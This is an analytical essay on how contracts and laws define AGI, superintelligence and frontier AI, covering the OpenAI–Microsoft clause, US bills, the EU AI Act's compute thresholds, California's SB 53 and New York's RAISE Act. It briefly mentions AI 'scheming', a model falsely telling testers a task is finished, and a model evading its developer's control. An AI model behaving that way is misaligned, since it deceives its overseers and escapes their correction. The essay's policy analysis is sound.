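Suppose OpenAI built a system that could design hundreds of profitable medicines, then gave the designs away. The system would be able to generate the profits but never would. A test of ability could end Microsoft's exclusive rights at once, based on a forecast, whereas a test of actual earnings might never end them. Even a complete record of the system's abilities wouldn't settle the forecast, because profits also depend on prices, competitors and how quickly customers buy.

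By mid-2025 the two chief executives were talking about AGI in ways that suited their companies' interests under the contract. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested it was close. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed "AGI hype" and proposed a different test, growth of 10 per cent a year in the world economy. At that rate the economy would double in just over seven years. Nobody could confirm such growth until well after the system that caused it had come into use. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. The negotiators also discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have kept the structure of the deal but raised the threshold for triggering the clause.

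### An expert panel, then a calendar

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft kept AGI in their contract but reduced what depended on it. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Piedmont Exedra (2026), reporting from the Musk trial, likewise wrote that Microsoft at first lacked rights after AGI and gained them in 2025.

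If the panel had confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would still have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. It would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted through 2030. The Decoder put the revenue share at 20 per cent, which would be $10 billion in a year when OpenAI took in $50 billion.

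OpenAI still stood to gain from a finding that it had achieved AGI, and only OpenAI could request one. The panel was a real improvement because OpenAI could no longer settle the question alone. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the panel would apply an existing definition or create its own.

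One of the October terms avoided the problem by limiting computing power. Microsoft could now pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models had to stay within those limits. The companies chose a numerical limit because they needed one that engineers could check before training a model.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April no longer mentioned AGI. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. GeekWire relays a report that the cap is $38 billion. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity. Field (2026) points out in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement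 is dead* that there is now no panel, and that OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What a "yes" would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's right to license the new technology |
| 2023, as reported | Also the ability to earn investors' maximum profits | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft approved | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
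| October 2025 | Not disclosed | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue share, exclusivity and research rights |
| April 2026 | Not mentioned | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

Both companies gained from the last change. Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration of AGI would cut off its payments, and OpenAI knew the most it would have to pay and could sell through other cloud companies. Dates and dollar caps are good replacements for AGI in a commercial deal because the companies can tell without an expert panel whether a date such as 2030 has arrived or a cap has been reached.

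They serve the clause's public purpose poorly. Calendar dates don't depend on what a model can do, and nothing in the April announcement would keep a world-changing system from being licensed on ordinary commercial terms. *Our structure*, OpenAI's current account of its governance, doesn't say who would determine that AGI had arrived.

The timing also affects how to read the claims about GPT-6 Astra. When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, OpenAI could neither gain nor lose anything from Microsoft by saying so under the published terms. A year earlier, a formal declaration would have been the first step towards ending the revenue share, so Microsoft would have asked which definition of AGI he was using.

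### The texts that name AGI or superintelligence

The United States has one recent law that names AGI, and it puts no duties on AI companies. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must meet quarterly and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*. Its senior defence officials must forecast the development of advanced AI, including AGI, study what rival countries are doing and draw up policies to reduce the risks.

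The idea began as an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in *S. 2604* (2025), a separate bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the compromise defence bill that December, and by then the committee's title referred only to AI futures. Lawfare reports that an earlier version of the defence act defined AGI, but the enacted version uses the term without defining it.

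That does little harm here, because a committee can study a vague subject, and nobody pays a fine or loses a licence if two of its members mean different things by AGI. The vagueness would matter if Congress reused the word in a law that regulated companies. LawAI notes that courts in many countries give legal terms their widely shared ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean. It is hard to say what the ordinary meaning of AGI is. Lawfare suggests AI that could automate most job functions that require human thinking, which is reasonable but defines AGI in terms of employment.

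Some proposals for the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act would again refer to AGI. With Honor's March list, *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), includes a proposal to add progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China. Another proposal would make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. LawAI's commentary on the later committee drafts mentions provisions on adversaries' AI capabilities, autonomous weapons and procurement.

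A report on China's progress would need a definition more than the steering committee does. LawAI describes research by Murdick and others that found that the definition of "AI research" affects which countries appear to be ahead. The same could easily happen with AGI. The United States and China might look close if analysts defined it by scores on mathematics problems, but the ranking could be quite different if they defined it by the share of office work done by machines.

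The bill with the strongest duties is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to create a programme within 90 days to test the most powerful AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Companies that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill is not in force, and LegisLetter lists its referral to a Senate committee as the latest action.

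The bill defines artificial superintelligence to describe a possible future that the government should plan for. According to Congress Docket's summary, the definition includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The duty to hand over a model for testing doesn't depend on this definition. It covers any "advanced artificial intelligence system", which the bill defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Energy Secretary could propose another definition of that term, subject to approval by Congress.

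This is a sensible division of labour, although some disputed words remain. The events that count as an "adverse AI incident" include loss of control and "scheming behavior". If a model tells its testers that it has finished a task when it hasn't, some evaluators would call that scheming and others would call it an error. Even a complete record of the model's output might not settle the matter if scheming requires something like an intention.

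### One definition applied to Astra

The definition of AGI in the earlier version of the defence act is short enough to test word by word. It covered systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Suppose that Congress revived it in a law that imposed duties on developers, and that two honest officials had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was covered. (OpenAI has since released a newer version, but the results already described for Astra are enough to show where the officials would disagree.)

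One official reads "the potential to" as covering only what Astra can do now, with the tools its users normally have. The other includes what it could do with better software around it or some further training. Astra's two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games give the broader reading some support, since only the software around the model had changed. But the broader reading has no clear limit, because nearly any large model has the potential to become a much better one with enough further training.

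Astra only has to equal people to meet the "match or exceed" standard, so this standard is easier to meet than the definition in OpenAI's contract. But the officials still have to decide how often Astra must succeed, and the length of the projects it can finish alone depends heavily on the success rate they choose.

"Human intelligence" in the draft could mean the intelligence of a typical adult or of an expert in each task. The term also refers to intelligence, while the tests measure results, so an official who believes that intelligence requires understanding could accept all of Astra's scores and still conclude that it doesn't meet the standard. The drafters' wording is typical of policymakers. LawAI cites a study by Krafft and colleagues in which policymakers more often used definitions based on humanlike performance, while AI researchers more often chose definitions based on technical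 function.

In the phrase "across most cognitive tasks," the word "cognitive" excludes physical work such as plumbing, which helps Astra. "Most" means more than half, but the officials still have to decide which list of tasks to use. If they count school and university subjects, Astra probably qualifies. If they weight tasks by the hours people spend on them, office work counts for far more than mathematics, and Astra's weaker results on office workflows become important.

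Better measurement would help with the last clause once somebody had chosen the list, but the officials could have perfect information and still give opposite answers on the other three.

The structure of the sentence makes exemption more likely, because a system has to satisfy every clause. A company can avoid the duties by winning the argument over any one clause, while the regulator has to win them all. If each of the four clauses had two defensible readings and Astra failed only under the stricter one, 15 of the 16 combinations would exempt it. A law meant to give early protection should instead lean towards covering systems. The words "the potential to" broaden the definition, but perhaps too much, since on the broadest reading they would cover systems that pose no unusual danger.

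### A proposed ban and a diplomatic term

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for development and "broad scientific consensus" that it could proceed safely and controllably. The statement has no legal force. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

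The campaign's description of superintelligence sets a far higher standard than the draft defence act's definition of AGI. A system that equalled an average adult on 60 per cent of cognitive tasks could meet that definition while falling well short of superintelligence. Astra may or may not be AGI under the draft wording, but it clearly isn't superintelligent by the campaign's description, because people still beat it at some ordinary tasks.

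The campaign's definition is easier to apply to today's models than to the next ones. It describes a finished system, but the proposed ban applies to development. Before a training run, neither the company nor an inspector can know whether the resulting model will outperform everyone at nearly everything. If tests later showed that it did, the company would already have broken the ban. To enforce such a ban, a government would need something it could check earlier, such as the size of the training run or what the previous model could do.

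After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI, which Axios reported as a "super intelligence" dialogue, and a channel for discussing AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

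The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. It therefore has no agreed text that might contain a definition of superintelligence.

As Bessent described it, though, the commitment hardly needs a definition of superintelligence, because it would apply to a simple targeting program as much as to a superintelligent one. The words that need defining are "involved" and "decision". A person who has four seconds to approve a target chosen by software is involved in some sense, but two governments could agree on exactly what superintelligence means and still disagree about whether that involvement is enough.

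### The case for keeping the words

These terms still have a place in governance. Many people fear machines that can outdo and perhaps overpower everyone, and "superintelligence" names that outcome. Voters can't tell from the number alone what a limit of 10²⁶ operations is for. The October 2025 statement was signed by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. It would have been hard to get all three to sign a statement about planning horizons and test protocols.

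Some of that agreement is probably shallow, since people who sign the same statement may want to stop different things. But this is less of a problem in campaigns and early diplomacy than in court. Two governments can start talking about incidents without knowing exactly where superintelligence begins.

Vague terms have also long worked in law. Drivers have to take "reasonable" care, and no statute lists every unreasonable thing a driver might do. A broad term can cover dangers its drafters didn't foresee, and it is harder to evade than a numerical limit that a developer can stay just below. But courts made "reasonable" usable by deciding thousands of cases, most of them after an accident. If superintelligence is as dangerous as advocates of a ban believe, there may not be a long series of small accidents to learn from.

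LawAI distinguishes communicative definitions, which make legislators' intention clear, from performative ones, which give people rights or obligations. This distinction suggests a compromise in which a law could use "superintelligence" in its preamble to explain its purpose and a more exact condition to determine who has obligations. Similarly, a drink-driving law exists because of impairment but convicts drivers on their blood-alcohol reading. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill comes fairly close to this approach. Legislators still need to find a condition that tracks the danger better than a count of arithmetic operations.

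### Autonomy, generality and ability together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, has proposed one. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* begins from two objections to the term "human-level" AI, which he sets out in the section "What are AGI and superintelligence?" People's abilities differ too much for there to be a single human level. Intelligence also has many dimensions, so a system will be far above people in some while still below them in others.

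Aguirre keeps the term AGI but divides it into three grades. "Weak" AGI does a broad range of tasks about as well as an average person, and "partial" AGI does them at expert level. "Full" AGI can do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help or oversight, which he notes no person can do. His full AGI is close to what his own institute's statement calls superintelligence, but his essay reserves that term for a system that outperforms the combined expertise of humanity. A treaty that used either term without defining it would invite disputes over its meaning, even among its supporters.

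Aguirre proposes that regulation instead look at three properties separately. *Autonomy* is how far a system can act without people directing it, *generality* is how many kinds of task it can handle, and *ability* (he says "intelligence") is how well it does them. He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems where all three are high, and that developers can build useful and much safer tools by keeping at least one low. In his scheme, requirements become stricter as a system becomes strong in one, two or all three.

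| System | Autonomy | Generality | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High |
| Chatbot that answers one question at a time | Low | High | High |
| Agent that runs long projects unaided | High | High | High |

The ratings are illustrative. The scheme explains why Deep Blue was harmless, since it only played chess and did nothing until someone set up a game. It also gives developers an alternative to stopping work. A company that wants to sell a very capable medical system can face lighter duties if it restricts the system to medicine or requires a doctor to approve each step.

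The biggest weakness is that autonomy isn't a fixed property of a model. A user can turn a chatbot into an agent with a short program that keeps feeding its answers back to it and gives it access to other software. If a regulator gave the chatbot a low autonomy rating based on how its developer sold it, that rating could become wrong within an afternoon. The rating should reflect what a determined user could make the model do, which is harder to test.

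A system can also be dangerous without being strong in all three. One that only designed pathogens would be low in generality and might have no autonomy, yet it could help someone kill a great many people. Aguirre's lighter tiers would impose some duties, but probably not in proportion to the harm such a system could do. His scheme is better suited to the risk that AI systems will escape human control than to the risk that people will misuse them, so a government worried about both would need separate thresholds for particular dangerous abilities.

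Regulators would still have to choose cut-offs, and would now need three, but the arguments would be narrower than the one over AGI. The scheme leaves little doubt about Astra's generality or ability, at least for work on a computer. The officials who disagreed over almost every phrase of the defence bill's definition would argue mainly about whether 12 hours of unsupervised work with a 50% success rate counts as high autonomy. A regulator can settle that by choosing a number of hours and a success rate before the next model arrives.

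## Laws that use computing power and generality instead

Legislators who impose duties on today's developers have mostly avoided the terms AGI and superintelligence. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, and newer statutes in California and New York identify powerful models mainly by how much arithmetic was used to train them. This is measured in FLOPs, which are single operations such as multiplying two numbers. The EU's best-known threshold is 10²⁵ FLOPs, which would take a current smartphone 100,000 years to perform, according to the Austrian regulator RTR.

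According to LawAI's summary, the lawyer Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, says a legal definition should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, and should cover neither too much nor too little. LawAI suggests that developers should also be able to tell in advance whether a rule will apply to them. The word "intelligent" does badly on nearly all of these criteria. A FLOP count does well on precision and advance notice, but it is much less clear whether it covers the right systems. Legislators also kept some disputed words alongside the number, and the difficult cases still depend on how those words are interpreted.

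### When a model counts as general

The AI Act gives every provider of a "general-purpose AI model" basic duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training content. A model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks are enough or how to count them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that a precise list of tasks isn't feasible. Their rough criterion for a general-purpose model is instead that it was trained using more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason". The criterion is meant to be simple to check, but its justification relies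 partly on the word "reason", which is as disputed as "understand".

The number comes from the Act's preamble, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and a large amount of training data should count as general. The Commission estimated the training computation of eight models of roughly that size. The two standards give different results for some of them. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, while one with 600 million parameters is above it because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

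Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10²². The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that the Act was not meant for some of its earlier examples, which were research models from universities and non-profits. This is a reasonable decision about who should have duties, but it has little to do with how general those models are.

The guidelines then describe several large models that are not general. Each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the threshold.

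| What the model was trained to do | Meets the rough criterion? | General-purpose if it does only this well? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Yes | No |
| Read text aloud | Yes | No |
| Sharpen or repair images | Yes | No |
| Write songs from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |
| Make sound effects, with some poor speech | Yes | No |
| Play chess or video games | No | No |
| Model the weather | No | No |

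The Commission puts the image models under "Yes" because they can generate images, although its criterion asks for images generated from text. The mismatch doesn't change the result, because models that narrow aren't general-purpose either way. Conversely, a model below 10²³ FLOP is still general-purpose if it turns out to have significant generality.

Two competent officials with a complete record of what a model does could still disagree about how general it is. If it transcribes, translates and summarises speech in 90 languages, one might count three closely related tasks and the other 270. This is a fault in the concept of generality, but it affects few important models, because the leading chatbots are general on any sensible count.

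Specialised models that could be dangerous are a more serious gap. Evo 2, a 2025 model that generates DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It probably isn't general-purpose by the reasoning that excludes weather models, and a far more dangerous successor wouldn't be either. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with this by setting a much lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

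### High-impact capabilities

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties, including safety evaluations, incident reports and stronger security. A model enters this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

This definition ranks models against each other. The Commission accepts that it doesn't refer to any fixed level of capability and expects the level to change. The best models would qualify even if they were harmless. A model one year behind them could fall outside the definition even if it could help to cause a catastrophe. The Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't solve the problem, because it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and so depends on the same ranking.

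European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says that the Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". In practice the Act uses computing power as the trigger, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training has finished.

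A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe. That seems right, since safeguards can fail or be removed, and checking them is one purpose of the duties.

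The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ FLOP, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training computation. Others cover the model's inputs and outputs, its benchmark results, and its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model.

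The benchmark criterion includes how well a model adapts to new tasks and how autonomous it is. These are close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning and to the autonomy in Aguirre's scheme, but the annex gives them no cut-offs or weights. The annex also mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, but the Commission couldn't designate a specialised DNA model on that basis, because it can only designate models that are already general-purpose.

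### What two trillion more tokens change

For an ordinary language model, the guidelines estimate the training computation with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A *token* is a word or part of a word. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter then takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

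Suppose that a developer is planning a model with 100 billion parameters and is choosing between two amounts of text:

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion = 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The smaller amount leaves the model below the EU line, and the larger amount puts it above. A formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 gives some idea of what the extra text would do. It predicts a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token:

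loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 411 ÷ tokens^0.28

The loss falls from about 1.848 to 1.845, a drop of less than 0.2%. This is a rough estimate because the researchers fitted the formula to smaller training runs, but it gives no reason to expect the second model to be noticeably more dangerous.

Any cut-off separates nearly identical cases, so this isn't a strong objection to the threshold. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.081% is hardly more impaired than one at 0.079%. Measurement error is a bigger problem. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%, a wider margin than the 13% gap between these two training runs. A developer who reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

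The rule of thumb can also overestimate the training compute of models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all its parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above the EU line. Counting only those used for each token gives the correct figure of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the line.

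### How well computation tracks capability

When developers scale up one design and keep the training method the same, more computation consistently produces better models. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing power among the few inputs to AI forecasts that have predictive value. Computation is a less reliable guide to performance when designs differ. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using about as much computation as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on nearly five times as much text, and it scored 67.5% on a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60% for Gopher.

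Training methods also improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that rate held after the AI Act came into force in August 2024, performance that required 10²⁵ FLOP then would require about 9 × 10²³ FLOP by December 2026. Even the slowest rate in the estimated range would cut the requirement by three-quarters.

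Three techniques have weakened the link further. One is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and its developer trains it to repeat what worked. DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into an experimental reasoning model, R1-Zero, whose score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. By DeepSeek's figures, this took about 4% of the chip-hours used to train V3. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. An outside company could therefore have made the same improvement to V3 without taking on those duties.

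The example shows that a FLOP can improve a model much more at one stage of training than at another. However, a mathematics score doesn't measure danger, and developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning. The EU count includes that compute.

Another technique is *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. DeepSeek distilled its finished reasoning model, R1, into a model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 55.5% on the same contest. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3%. The Commission's guidelines require a developer to count the computation that produced the answers, unless the answers are public, but not the computation that trained the larger model. A small model can therefore gain abilities that took 10²⁶ FLOP to develop, while its developer reports a tiny fraction of that.

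Users can also run a model with more computation, which raised the scores of o3 and Astra on the ARC puzzles without increasing their total training computation.

Despite these results, a very high count is still good evidence that a model was among the most capable when its developer trained it. But a low count has become poor evidence that a model is weak, so a threshold based on training computation will tend to trigger too late for small models built with the latest methods.

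### The case for a first filter

Supporters of computing thresholds know most of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training computation as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and choose safeguards by other means. The Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one currently available.

The strongest argument for a computing-power threshold is that it gives early warning. Developers have to reserve huge numbers of chips before a large training run, so they know in advance roughly how much computation it will use. No capability test can give that much warning, because the model has to exist before anyone can test it. The amount of computation also doesn't depend on how well anyone designs or words a test.

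Benchmarks, the obvious alternative to a computing threshold, have their own problems. The EU's AI Office thought them "too immature" to classify models reliably, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Even a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, supports using computation for now. It argues that the amount of data is a worse guide because quality matters more, and it also asks for an alternative route based on capabilities.

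The amount of computation is harder to dispute than "intelligence", though developers can still argue about what to include. The Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic training examples that are later discarded, provided that the developer uses others from the same batch. It excludes failed experiments that only taught the researchers something. Both choices are defensible, and they could matter a great deal to a developer near the threshold.

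A computing threshold used as a filter also needs a good second stage. Under the AI Act, that stage consists of hearing providers' objections and designating dangerous models that fall below the threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 made a review of the threshold a priority for the year but put the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. If the Commission keeps to those priorities, it will adjust the threshold while neglecting the stage meant to correct misclassifications.

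It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By the following spring, tens of models were on course to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

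The Act's wording supports two aims, so arguments about the number can't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. Covering only "the most advanced models" would mean raising it as the leading models advance, while better training methods are a reason to lower it if the law is meant to cover any model that could do a certain amount of harm. The best reason for raising the threshold is that models trained with about this much computation have been in public use since 2023 without causing a catastrophe, which suggests that it was originally set lower than necessary. That record is weaker evidence about the safety of a new model trained with the same amount of computation and much better methods.

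The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the main revision of the Act so far and in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the definition of a general-purpose model or the articles on systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

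### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 partly because it selected models by size and cost, leaving out smaller specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by size. It took effect in January 2026 and covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law mainly requires transparency and incident reports, which is less than the vetoed bill required, so a crude threshold does less damage.

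| Rule | Training computation | Other main condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10²³ FLOP, as a guide | Significant generality |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | High-impact capabilities |
| California | Over 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| New York, from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue over $500 million |

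The example model with 17 trillion training tokens would therefore face the EU's heavier duties but would need almost ten times as much computation to come under California's SB 53. SB 53 also requires a frontier model to be "designed for generality of output". This test depends on what the developer intended, whereas the EU's depends on the generality the model displays.

SB 53 also defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon; by engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or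 by evading the control of its developer or user.

A test that compares a model's conduct with human crimes is much closer to the public's concern than a FLOP count, and it doesn't require anyone to say that the model is intelligent or wants anything. But officials still have to consider a state of mind, because killing someone is murder only if the killer had a certain one. An official has to imagine a person doing what the model did and decide what that person would have intended.

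New York's RAISE Act initially set a higher threshold for harm, at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, including on the revenue threshold. A new state office will publish annual reports.

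California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the definitions are simple to apply and whether outsiders can verify whether a developer is covered. These are good criteria, but they favour computing power over capability tests, which come later and are harder to check. The department isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

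### Whether a program "infers"

The EU AI Act's rules on products such as hiring and credit-scoring software apply only to an "AI system", which Article 3 defines as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". California's definition of an AI model also uses the verb "infer".

"Infer" has several established meanings. A statistician infers an average from a sample, a logician infers a conclusion from premises, and engineers call any run of a trained model "inference". On a broad reading, a spreadsheet that predicts next month's sales would qualify. The Act's preamble therefore describes inference as going beyond basic data processing and excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

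The Commission tried to draw this line in separate guidelines in February 2025. It counted old-fashioned expert systems as AI, since they apply reasoning rules to facts supplied by human specialists. It excluded chess programs that search through moves and score positions with a hand-built formula, so Deep Blue would probably not count as an AI system. The Commission also appears to have excluded some uses of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, while acknowledging that the method can infer.

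Logistic regression has been a common way to score loan applicants for decades. Suppose that one bank uses it and another uses a neural network, and that both reject exactly the same people. If the exclusion covers the first bank's program, only the second bank will have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when they take effect in December 2027. The rejected applicants are equally badly off, and knowing everything about both programs wouldn't settle the disagreement over what "infers" means. The dispute hardly matters for large language models, since nobody doubts that they infer in the Act's sense.

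### Regulating verbs instead of nouns

Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley anticipated this kind of problem in their 2020 article "You Might Be a Robot". They argued that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a robot or of AI, and that laws written with one machine in mind keep covering others. They advised legislators to "regulate verbs, not nouns", meaning that laws should restrict harmful conduct regardless of what carries it out. If a law has to distinguish robots from other things, courts should decide case by case. If a fixed definition is unavoidable, it should be temporary, and regulators should write it because they can change it faster than legislators can.

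Schuett reached a similar conclusion in 2023. He advised policymakers to define the scope of a law by the sources of risk they care about instead of using the term "AI". Those sources could be particular technical methods, uses or capabilities. Legislators could regulate facial recognition, for example, without deciding whether it is intelligent.

This works very well for the two banks, because a rule about automated loan decisions would cover both of them whether or not their systems "infer." It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single use and may acquire a dangerous one after release. A rule against helping to make a biological weapon also doesn't identify in advance which of the thousands of developers should test for that ability. Requiring all of them to test would be expensive and mostly pointless, so somebody has to choose a group to start with and find a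 term that defines it.

Defining the risk doesn't end disputes about words either. "Expert-level assistance" describes a source of risk, as Schuett recommends, but two specialists could still disagree about whether a model's answer qualified. That would be better than arguing over "intelligence", because their disagreement would at least be about something connected to the harm.

SB 53 combines the two approaches by using a noun to select developers and verbs to describe the catastrophes they should try to prevent. The AI Act formally follows Casey and Lemley's advice about temporary definitions, because the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that nearly two years after the Act came into force, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and national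 governments had urged it to make one.

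## When AI speeds up AI research: a threshold and its rewordings

A threshold can avoid the word "intelligence" by counting computing power. The leading AI companies have another way to avoid it in their safety frameworks, the published policies that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs: they ask how much AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. The concern is *recursive self-improvement*, a feedback loop in which each generation of models helps to build the next one sooner, so that dangerous abilities of every kind may arrive before anyone is ready for them.

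Among thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's is the best documented. Anthropic reworded it three times between March 2025 and July 2026, and it now depends mainly on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. In November 2026, well-informed people still disagreed about whether the company had crossed it, even though that sounds much easier to settle than whether a machine is intelligent.

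### Four wordings

From March 2025, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained two thresholds for AI research. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) describes the lower one as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work and the higher one as the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

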